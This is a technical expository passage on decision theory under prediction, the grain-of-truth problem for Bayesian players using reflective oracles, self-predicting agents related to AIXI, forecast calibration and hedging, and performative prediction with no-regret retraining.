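Solomon defends a version of causal decision theory that allows for risk aversion. He discusses a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which a person can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40, and a reliable predictor tries to frustrate the choice. If the predictor expected the person to take box A, A is empty and B contains $100. If it expected B, the contents are reversed. If it expected the envelope, each box contains $50. The two boxes always contain $100 between them, so at least one is worth $50 or more on average, and ordinary causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the rational choice.

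In Solomon's version, which uses a theory by Lara Buchak, a person gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring its probability. If she thinks the predictor expected the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25, each box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25², or $31.25, so she prefers the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, her deliberation settles on taking the envelope with probability about 0.85.

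Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, adds an earlier choice between taking $35 and facing the predictor. An ordinary causal theorist expects that he would take a box and lose out, so he accepts the $35, even though he could have faced the predictor and taken the $40 in the envelope. Solomon's risk-averse theorist avoids settling for $35 if he can expect to choose the envelope. Causal theorists who think this risk aversion is irrational cannot use this defence.

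Risk aversion only partly protects the buyer from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. If the buyer squares probabilities and thinks a box has an even chance of containing $3, he values the purchase at −$1 + $3 × 0.25, or −$0.25, and declines. But as he becomes confident that he will decline, he also becomes confident that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes, so buying looks attractive again.

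Evidential theorists can lose money predictably too. Arntzenius describes a long series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. Mary must bet on each game. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. A bet on the Red Sox pays more if she hears that she will win, and loses less if she hears that she will lose. An evidential theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 0.7 per game on average. A causal theorist ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees, and gains 0.7 per game on average.

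Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge a similar difficulty for evidential theorists in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Before seeing the contents, an evidential theorist would pay to commit herself to taking only one box, but once she sees them, she takes both.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares reject both theories in favour of *functional decision theory*. On their account, a person should treat her decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked out, and ask what would follow if that procedure had a different output. The traveller then reasons that if she chose Aleppo, Death would have predicted Aleppo. When the journey costs 1 and she has no coin, she stays in Damascus, as an evidential theorist would. If she can buy a coin whose tosses Death cannot foresee, she does.

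## Learning about other agents who are learning about you

The traveller in Damascus knows how reliable Death's predictions are, and the buyer knows the seller's record. Players who meet for the first time have no such information, so they have to learn how the others behave by playing against them, while the others are learning about them.

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn by Bayes' rule in a game they repeat forever. In such a game, a strategy is a rule that gives a probability for each next action based on the history of play. Each player starts with prior probabilities for the others' strategies, updates them after every round, and maximises expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if the players' priors contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive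 prior probability to the strategies the others actually use.

The prior probability a player gives to the opponent's real strategy, the grain of truth, can be small. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits. A player who gives the real strategy a prior probability of 1/1000 gives any sequence of the opponent's moves at least a thousandth of its true probability. Over the whole infinite game, the player's total penalty can therefore exceed that of someone who knows the strategy by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Recurring errors would push the excess past this limit, so the player's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

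### The grain of truth problem

The condition is hard to meet because it applies to every player. Suppose all the players have priors over the same class of strategies. Each player uses a best response to its prior, and the others can count on learning that response only if it is in the class. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

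A class containing only one equilibrium strategy for each player has the property, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example that works, based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated game, let the strategy gₜ cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The strategy g∞ never defects first. The class consists of these *grim trigger* strategies.

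If a player believes that the opponent uses a grim trigger strategy, the player knows that the opponent will defect forever after any defection. The best reply is then to do the same. Until then, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if at all. Each choice gives a grim trigger strategy, so the best response is also a grim trigger strategy, whatever the player's prior over the opponent's strategies in this class. Leike and colleagues note that two such players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

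This no longer holds if we add *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that each round counts half as much as the one before. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting are each worth 6, but alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.67. A player who is almost certain of facing tit-for-tat should therefore alternate, which is neither tit-for-tat nor a grim trigger strategy.

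We could add the alternating strategy to the class, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that enlarging the class changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again be outside the class. A solution must be a fixed point of this process, a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs over its strategies. The class of all computable strategies is not a fixed point, because a player usually needs more computing power than the opponents to respond optimally to all of them.

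### Two impossibility theorems

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in repeated games such as matching pennies, no class of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. Wyeth and colleagues list them as follows:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
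- **Purity:** for every strategy in the class that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a near-best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows roughly how they conflict. Suppose the first player, who wins if the coins match, uses a near-best response S from the class. By purity, the class contains a deterministic version of S, called D. By symmetry, it also contains a strategy for the second player that always shows the opposite of D's coin. The first player must be able to learn this strategy, and should then match the second player's coin almost every time. But D never matches it, and S makes the same choice as D with more than some fixed probability in each round, so S keeps losing rounds that it could win.

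Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different obstacle in 2001. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to the players' payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and the random amounts reduce the probability of an exact tie to zero. Each player therefore definitely chooses one side. If they could predict each other, one of them would be passing up a certain win, so either they fail to learn to predict each other or they do not act on their predictions.

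This does not contradict Harsanyi's purification result, which assumes that opponents cannot predict the small private variations in a player's payoffs. If those payoffs stay fixed while the game repeats, however, the opponent has unlimited time to learn what the player does.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues proposed a solution in which all the players have access to the same reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues worked it out more fully. The construction has three steps.

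1. **List the class.** Each program that can consult the oracle becomes a strategy if it takes the history of play as input and outputs an action. The list can include programs that never stop, because the oracle supplies their missing probabilities. The resulting class includes every computable strategy.
2. **Mix the class.** Give each strategy a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average is itself a strategy, called ζ, and a program with the oracle can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. ζ *dominates* the class, which means that for each strategy there is a positive constant c such that ζ gives every history at least c times the probability that the strategy gives it. A player who expects the opponent to behave like ζ therefore has a grain of truth about every strategy in the class.
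3. **Respond to the mixture.** A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead, since distant rewards count for very little. Estimates alone can't detect an exact tie, so the program leaves the final choice to the oracle, with the same kind of question that the agents in one-shot games ask. This best response is a program that consults the oracle, so it is in the class.

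Priors that favour short programs make the second step harder. Their weights may add up to less than 1, and a program may be able to approximate them only from below. The weighted average is then not a complete strategy. Wyeth and colleagues write a program Q that estimates each next-action probability as a ratio. The numerator is the average's probability for the history extended by that action, and the denominator is the probability that Q's own completed version assigns to the history so far. Q gets the denominator by querying the oracle about itself instead of running itself. The completed version of Q still dominates the class and serves as ζ.

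Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class lacks purity. Consider a strategy for matching pennies that in round t queries the oracle about whether the tth program on the list is more likely than not to show heads, and then does the opposite. If the tth program is deterministic, this strategy is certain to differ from it in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes some action to which the contrary strategy gives probability 0, whereas purity would require at least one that never does. Leike and colleagues point out that every environment has a deterministic best response, but that this response is typically outside the class.

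Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because the class is countable. Their random payoffs can be any real numbers in a range, and programs with the oracle can compute almost none of these. The oracle can also create exact ties, because it determines how to complete the programs that never stop, and those programs contribute to ζ and so to the value of each coin. The solution therefore does not contradict their theorem, and it relies on payoffs that the players' programs can compute.

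### Convergence when the players know the game

The first convergence theorem covers a computable game that the players repeat forever, each seeing everyone's actions. Every player believes that each opponent independently behaves like ζ, and uses the best response to that belief described above. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for every ε above 0, with probability 1, from some round onward the players behave almost as they would in an ε-approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. "Almost" means that, with high probability, the chances of future events are within ε of those in such an equilibrium. The players need not know each other's payoffs or that the others are Bayesian.

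Suppose two such players repeat matching pennies and care very little about future rounds. The theorem implies that they eventually show heads with probability close to 0.5. They randomise only when heads and tails have exactly equal value to them, so such ties must occur in almost all late rounds. If the first player showed heads 90% of the time, the second would learn this and show tails, and the first would then learn that and switch to tails.

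The players do not start at this equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues see no reason for a Bayesian to use equilibrium odds against a stranger. A player who notices that their rock-paper-scissors opponent usually chooses rock should choose paper. Even odds emerge in matching pennies because the players learn each other's habits.

### When the players do not know the game

Bayesian players who do not know the game can fail to reach equilibrium even though they have a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players repeat matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. The first player repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Each player's prior assigns high probability to never being rewarded again after any departure from this pattern, so neither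 experiments. They are far from equilibrium, since either could win every round by changing strategy.

The agents accurately predict what happens, but they never test their beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this problem is general. In any environment, and for any deterministic strategies, each player can hold beliefs that make its strategy look optimal and that nothing it sees will contradict.

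*Thompson sampling* avoids this by making players experiment. A player using it draws a hypothesis about the environment at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a period, and then draws again. Each period has to be long enough that the rounds after it carry only a small share of the remaining discounted reward, and this share shrinks towards zero over time. In the example, each player would sometimes draw a hypothesis on which breaking the pattern is safe, try it, and find that nothing terrible happens.

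The second convergence theorem is that n players can use limit-computable strategies, based on Thompson sampling, that approach best responses in any computable game. For every ε above 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1 as play continues. The game need not be a repeated one, and the players need not know at the start that the others exist.

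This covers far more games, but the guarantee is weaker in two ways. There may be no single round after which every player always responds well, and the players need not respond well to situations that never arise. The theorem's standard for a strategy is also the best that the player can still achieve, so a permanent loss caused by experimenting does not count against the player.

### What the later treatment corrected

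Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-authored the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It focused on unknown games and said that the result for known games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, without constructing the class of strategies or giving a proof. It also wrongly said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper supplies the class, the mixture ζ and the proof. It also notes that the weights in Thompson sampling must sum to 1, since otherwise a player might fail to draw any hypothesis.

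The convergence theorem for unknown games is essentially the same in both papers. An announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, describes the later paper as mostly expanding definitions and algorithms that the earlier one left implicit.

### Predictors that belong to their own class

Solomonoff induction, the weighted combination of all programs' predictions, has the same difficulty as Bayesian players, because a world that contains such a predictor falls outside the class it covers. The same limitation applies to *AIXI*, an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to a version of Solomonoff induction. Giving every program a reflective oracle removes this limitation, and the Bayesian players above are in effect reflective versions of AIXI.

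*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* shows what this does for prediction alone. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The reflective predictor always learns the repetition, whereas the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn it if an adversary uses that predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits. The proof compares the reflective predictor with a rival that applies the rule to even bits and copies the reflective predictor's forecasts for odd bits. The rival is in the reflective predictor's class, so the reflective predictor's total penalty can exceed the rival's by at most a fixed amount, say 20 bits. The two have equal penalties on the odd bits and the rival has none on the even bits, so the reflective predictor's penalty on the even bits is at most 20 bits. That penalty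 grows by at least one bit each time it gives the correct even bit a probability of 0.5 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

The reflective predictor is also *calibrated* on every sequence, which means that for its forecasts in any range, such as 0.6 to 0.7, the share of 1s ends up within that range. (This share gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of the range, and the result holds only if the predictor keeps making forecasts inside it.) Suppose each bit is 1 exactly when the forecast probability of a 1 is below 0.8. If the forecasts were often well below 0.8, all the bits that followed them would be 1, and if they were often well above 0.8, all the bits that followed them would be 0. In either case the forecasts would not be calibrated, so they must converge to 0.8, and so does the share of 1s. For the similar sentences that a logical inductor prices, the share of true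 ones need not converge. The predictor has the advantage of seeing each outcome before making its next forecast.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans its future actions, so it never has to predict them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms corrupts the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms because it would plan to behave properly each time. Wyeth's agent chooses only its next action and predicts the rest. It applies reflective Solomonoff induction to its own actions as well as its observations, so it can learn that it misbehaves in those rooms.

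This can make the agent distrust itself. Suppose it wants to swim to another island but would rather stay where it is than drown. It swims well but is not certain that it would choose to swim once in the water, so it may never jump in and learn whether it would. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep following its rule, but has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof fails because the agent can undervalue actions it does not expect to take.

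An earlier design, *Self-AIXI*, also predicts its own actions, but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its designers assumed that its own strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle makes this possible. The argument that Self-AIXI eventually matches an agent that plans far ahead needs a further assumption, which roughly rules out cases like the swimmer's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff-style predictors do not satisfy this assumption.

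That paper develops its own predictor, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions only about the inductor, such as whether the inductor gives the next bit a probability above p, and may randomise only when that probability equals p. The inductor is a weighted mixture of programs that can consult this oracle. The paper proves that such an inductor exists and that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any world that one of these programs generates, including worlds that contain agents using the inductor.

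Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor gives no weight to runs that never end. The tradeoff is that all agents must share one prior, and a program must set a limit on its oracle calls before producing each bit, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

The paper's agents also treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, as in evidential decision theory. Two copies may therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Under certain conditions on their beliefs, such agents converge to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds optimally to beliefs that are consistent with its experience. This is a weak guarantee, since the players stuck in the matching pennies pattern are also in such an equilibrium.

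| Construction | What its theorems guarantee | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian players (Wyeth and colleagues) | Play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium | Known repeated game |
| Thompson sampling (Leike and colleagues) | The chance of a near-best response tends to 1 | Ignores losses from experiments |
| Reflective Solomonoff predictor (*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*) | Learns partial rules and is calibrated on every sequence | Takes no actions |
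| Reflective universal inductor (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*) | Forecasts converge to the true probabilities | One prior and limited planning |
| Self-predicting agent (Wyeth) | Forecasts converge along the agent's actual path | No working proof of good choices |

### One oracle for everyone

Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". The strategies are only limit-computable, so a player who had to move now might be acting on a completely wrong guess. The 10-bit bound in the earlier example limits the total error of a player who can calculate the forecasts exactly, but it doesn't limit how long the calculation takes.

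The assumption that all players share one oracle is harder to defend. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for an agent predicting itself, which can use one oracle for all its beliefs.

In simple cases, learning makes a shared oracle less necessary. The two drivers who collided because they used different oracles might meet repeatedly. If one always kept right, the other would soon learn this, because the class for any oracle includes the ordinary program that always keeps right. But if both drivers use best responses that depend on their own oracles, one driver's strategy may be outside the class that the other considers. The convergence theorems then do not guarantee that they will ever learn to predict each other.

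## Publishing forecasts when people react to the number drawn

A reflective oracle gives each program that consults it a fresh random answer, which no other program can access. But if a river agency draws its forecast at random and publishes it, the whole town knows the number before deciding what to do.

In the flood example, the town supplied the randomness by drawing lots when the forecast was exactly 0.6. Most audiences have no reason to do that. Suppose instead that the town puts up its barriers if the forecast is above 0.6 and not otherwise. The chance of a flood is still 0.3 with barriers and 0.8 without. No single forecast is correct, so any randomness has to come from the agency.

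### Reacting to the odds or to the draw

If the agency draws each forecast from two numbers, 0.59 and 0.61, the effect depends on what the town knows when it acts.

If the town has to decide before the draw, it can react only to the odds. Suppose it puts up barriers when the average forecast under those odds is above 0.6. On 60% of days, the agency draws 0.61 with probability 0.49, so the average is just below 0.6, the town does nothing, and the chance of a flood is 0.8. On the other 40%, it draws 0.61 with probability 0.51, and the town acts. Because the odds are nearly the same on both kinds of day, each number is drawn on nearly the same mix of days, and floods follow both numbers about 60% of the time.

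If the town waits for the draw, a forecast of 0.59 always leads to a 0.8 chance of a flood, and 0.61 always leads to 0.3. The agency can only make these errors cancel. If it draws 0.59 with probability w, its average forecast equals the overall chance of a flood when

0.59w + 0.61(1 − w) = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w),

which gives a w of about 0.596. The average forecast is then 0.598, as it was when the town's response followed a ramp from 0.59 to 0.61.

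| | Town reacts to the odds | Town reacts to the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Floods after a forecast of 0.59 | 60.5% | 80% |
| Floods after a forecast of 0.61 | 59.5% | 30% |
| Floods overall | 60% | 59.8% |

When the town reacts to the number drawn, both published numbers are badly wrong, and anyone who compares the days on which each number was published will notice. But a reader who rounds forecasts to one decimal place sees 0.6 every day, which is right on average.

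This works only because the two numbers are close together. The agency could also balance its errors by drawing 0 with probability 0.467 and 1 otherwise, but a flood would then follow 80% of its announcements that a flood was impossible.

### Calibration against any weather

The agency in the first case knew the town's rule when it chose its odds. Statisticians have asked whether a forecaster can do as well without knowing how outcomes arise. They usually require forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.7.

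In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that forecasters who update by Bayes' rule are certain, according to their own prior, that they will be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any of them could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Oakes imagines that nature knows the forecasting method and sets the chance of rain to f(x) after a forecast of x:

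- If x is at most 1/2, f(x) = x + 1/2.
- If x is above 1/2, f(x) = 1 − x.

This response function has no fixed point. When the forecast is 0.3, for example, it rains with probability 0.8, so the share of rainy days approaches 80% as such days accumulate.

Under Oakes's rule, a forecaster can still be nearly right, since a forecast of 0.51 makes the chance of rain 0.49. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) mentions a harsher rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, every forecast is then off by at least 0.5.

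Nature can apply either rule to any deterministic method, because anyone who knows the method can work out the next forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can be calibrated, to within any chosen margin, against every sequence of weather. This holds even if Nature knows the method, the odds and all past draws, as long as it chooses each day's weather without seeing that day's draw.

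### How forecast hedging works

Foster and Hart give a simple method, called *forecast hedging*, for yes-or-no events such as rain. The forecaster chooses from an evenly spaced grid of probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each probability has a running *gap*, which is the number of rainy days when it was the forecast minus the number expected at that probability. If it rained on 6 of the 10 days with a forecast of 0.4, the gap at 0.4 is 6 − 4 = 2. If it rained on 9 of the 20 days with a forecast of 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 9 − 10 = −1. The forecaster uses these gaps to choose each day's forecast.

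1. If some number on the grid has a gap of 0, forecast that number.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring numbers such that the lower has a positive gap and the higher a negative one.
3. Draw one of the two, with odds that make the average gap 0.

The pair in step 2 always exists. A rain forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so the gap changes sign somewhere between them on the grid. In the example, the forecaster draws 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3.

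To measure the track record, square all the gaps and add them up. A new day with forecast c changes the gap at c by 1 − c if it rains and by −c if it doesn't. This changes the sum of squares by roughly twice the old gap times that amount. (The exact change includes a further term of at most 1, which is negligible over many days.) The average change is therefore

- 2 × (1/3 × 2 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.13 if it rains, and
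- 2 × (−1/3 × 2 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.13 if it stays dry.

The weather makes no difference. The remaining error comes from the distance between the grid points 0.4 and 0.5, and a finer grid reduces it. A variant of the method that uses average errors instead of gaps limits the long-run calibration error to half the grid spacing.

Now suppose nature sees the draw and makes it rain after 0.4 but not after 0.5. Both outcomes widen the existing gap, and the average change rises from 0.13 to 1.47. The hedge works only if nature has to choose the same weather for both possible draws.

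Foster and Hart remark that "backcasting" would be a better name for the method, since it offsets past errors and contains no information about tomorrow. So a good calibration record is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the weather.

### When a definite forecast is enough

Ordinary calibration treats 0.499 and 0.501 as unrelated forecasts. Foster and Hart define a weaker standard, *continuous calibration*, which divides each day's error among overlapping groups of similar forecasts, in shares that change continuously with the forecast. The forecaster passes if the errors within every group cancel in the long run.

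Deterministic forecasts can meet this standard even if the weather can depend on each forecast in any way. Suppose again that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, and that the forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501. It rains after every 0.499 and never after 0.501, but in a group that weights the two numbers almost equally, it rains about half the time. A narrower group could still separate them, so the forecaster has to keep bringing the two numbers closer together.

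Each day, the forecaster looks for a number at which past errors cancel. Perdomo describes K29, a method by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues that does this for single events. For each candidate p, it adds up all past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors from forecasts similar to p. If the total at p = 1 is not negative, it forecasts 1. If the total at p = 0 is not positive, it forecasts 0. Otherwise the total changes sign between 0 and 1, and repeatedly halving the interval finds a point where it is zero. Forecasting several events at once requires finding, in every round, a fixed point whose existence Brouwer's theorem guarantees. The random method needs only an optimal strategy for a two-player zero-sum game, which is easier to compute.

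Whether the weaker standard is good enough depends on the readers. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who lands in a city and unpacks an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 70%. Near 70% the choice hardly matters, so the traveller loses little by deciding at random, with the probability of unpacking the umbrella rising gradually with the forecast. Such a reader treats 69.9% and 70.1% almost alike and doesn't need exact calibration. A town that switches abruptly at 0.6 does need exact calibration, but the abrupt switch makes the forecasts on either side of 0.6 wrong.

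Foster and Hart prove that players in a repeated game are close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds if they keep choosing approximate best responses to continuously calibrated, deterministic forecasts of play. The players need no prior beliefs about each other's strategies, so the result doesn't depend on a grain-of-truth assumption. With random calibrated forecasts, the result is weaker. The long-run average of play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a common signal may link the players' choices.

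### Models that shape their own data

Organisations that forecast many cases usually use a *model*, a rule that turns each person's record into a forecast, and retrain it as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of models that change the data they are trained to predict.

In this theory, using a model θ produces data with distribution D(θ). A *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a data point. The squared loss, for example, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so an organisation that retrains on data from D(θ) gets the same model back.

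For a single event and squared loss, a stable model is the same as a consistent forecast. After a forecast of p, the event's true probability is r(p), which is also the forecast with the lowest expected squared loss. So p is stable exactly when r(p) = p.

Wisconsin's public schools provide a real example of a threshold. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, using more than 40 facts about each (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, say that public schools often assign help to students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff. They report that in Wisconsin the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff and is higher for students at or below it. It is less clear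 what schools did to cause the jump. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave them no rules for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of how they responded.

A jump in this direction can remove every consistent forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cutoff is 0.8 and that students with a certain record graduate with probability 0.85 if they get help and 0.75 if they don't. A forecast of 0.8 or less is too low because it brings help, and any higher forecast is too high because it doesn't. If the state drew 0.79 or 0.81 for each student with even odds, the average forecast and the graduation rate would both be 0.8. But two students with identical records could get different forecasts, and because students and schools respond to the number drawn, only one would get help.

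### Retraining on everything so far

Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper includes an example with no stable model. It is the harsh weather rule with a small change at the threshold. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher. An organisation that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

Suppose instead that it starts at 1/2 and retrains on all past outcomes. With squared loss, the best forecast for a set of outcomes is their average, so each forecast below equals the average in the row above.

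| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Average outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 1/2 |

The forecast is 1/2 in every odd round and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in every even round t. (Farina and Perdomo print a different formula, in which the forecasts approach 1/2 from below. It already fails in round 2, when the only outcome so far is 1 and the forecast must therefore be 1.)

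Suppose the organisation stops retraining after an even number of rounds, T, and then draws each new forecast with equal probability from the T forecasts it has used. Half the draws are 1/2 and produce an outcome of 1, while the other half are above 1/2 and produce 0. The best single forecast for these data is 1/2, with an average loss of 1/4. The mixture's average loss is higher because half of its forecasts are above 1/2, but the difference falls from 0.176 for T = 6 to 0.018 for T = 100 and 0.0024 for T = 1,000.

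Farina and Perdomo call a mixture of models ε-performatively stable if no single model outperforms it by more than ε on the data that results from deploying the mixture. The mixture in the example can be made ε-performatively stable for any ε > 0.

Once the draw is known, however, the outcome is certain to be 1 if the forecast was exactly 1/2 and 0 if it was higher. The mixture is still nearly stable because the definition compares it only with single models, each of which gives the same forecast whichever number was drawn. The rule "predict 1 after a draw of 1/2, and 0 otherwise" would have no loss, but the definition doesn't include it in the comparison.

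No mixture in this example is exactly stable. Every forecast above 1/2 has a loss greater than 1/4, and a mixture without such forecasts would always produce an outcome of 1, which a constant forecast of 1 would predict perfectly. An exact solution is possible if the audience randomises at the threshold, but a forecaster who randomises instead can only approach one.

### Why learning without regret leads to stability

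Farina and Perdomo prove that the same construction works for any response, even a discontinuous one. It requires a *no-regret* algorithm. In each round t, the algorithm picks a model θₜ without using randomness, and nature then picks a data point zₜ, which may depend on θₜ. The algorithm's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data points. The algorithm has no regret if regret divided by T falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever data points nature picks.

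Let the mixture draw one of θ₁, …, θ_T with equal probability, and let θ* be any comparison model. The main step is to show that θ* does at most slightly better than the mixture.

1. Let dₜ be the expected loss of θₜ minus the expected loss of θ*, both on data from D(θₜ). The mixture's expected loss exceeds the rival's by the average of d₁, …, d_T.
2. In round t, the algorithm commits to θₜ before people respond with a data point zₜ from D(θₜ). Given everything that happened earlier, the difference between the two losses on zₜ therefore has an expected value of exactly dₜ.
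3. The sum of the dₜ thus has the same expected value as the sum of the observed differences. That sum is at most the regret, because θ* cannot do better than the best single model in hindsight.
4. Dividing by T, the rival's expected advantage over the mixture is at most regret/T.

The argument never compares the data from two different models, so D(θ) doesn't have to change smoothly with θ. It relies on the regret guarantee holding even when the data depend on the drawn θₜ, because people see the drawn forecast before they react to it.

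Retraining on all past data has no regret for squared loss on a single number. The standard bound on its regret after T rounds is 1 + ln T, which guarantees a margin of 0.056 after 100 rounds. In the example, the margin was 0.018. Retraining only on the latest outcome does not meet this no-regret condition. In the example, its loss is 1 in every round, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4. An even mixture of its forecasts, 0 and 1, has the right average but is far from stable.

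The theorem also covers gradient descent, which moves the model a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. When several forecasters affect the outcome, as competing navigation apps affect traffic, the mixture is stable for each of them if they all use no-regret algorithms. They must all draw the same past round, because the guarantee does not extend to independent draws.

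### Tests that a random predictor can pass

Stability is a weak condition because it only rules out better alternatives. Perdomo (2025) proves a stronger guarantee for cases where forecasts influence outcomes but not people's records.

Perdomo starts from a list of tests. Each test gives a weight c(x, p) between −1 and 1 to a person with record x and forecast p. The predictor passes a test if the average of c(x, p)(p − y) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome. Perdomo identifies this with the aim of Simon, and of Grunberg and Modigliani, in 1954. A test that gives a weight of 1 to one school's students and 0 to everyone else requires the same match within that school.

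The predictor comes from a method such as K29, which issues forecasts for n rounds and observes how people really respond. For each new person, it then picks one of the n rules it has used, with equal odds. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on every test is at most

R(n)/n + 4√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n),

where N is the number of tests and R(n) is a bound on the method's total weighted error over the n rounds. For K29, R(n) is at most √(nN) if the weights vary continuously with the forecast. With 100 tests, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.010 + 0.012 = 0.022. The response may jump anywhere, as long as the outcomes lie in a bounded range.

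The tests, however, must be continuous in the forecast. Suppose r(p) is p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. Perdomo mixes 0.5 and a slightly higher number with even odds. The first is 0.01 too low and the second 0.01 too high, so the errors almost cancel in any test that gives the two numbers similar weights. A test that counts only forecasts of exactly 0.5 is discontinuous, and it detects the error however close the second number is.

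A predictor that passes suitable tests is also performatively stable for squared loss. For any rival forecast h,

(y − h)² = (y − p)² + 2(y − p)(p − h) + (p − h)².

If the predictor passes the tests with weights p and h, the middle term averages zero. The last term is never negative, so the rival's average loss is at least as high as the predictor's. Calibration is therefore the stricter of the two standards, although a calibrated forecast can still be bad.

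### The difficulty of finding one stable model

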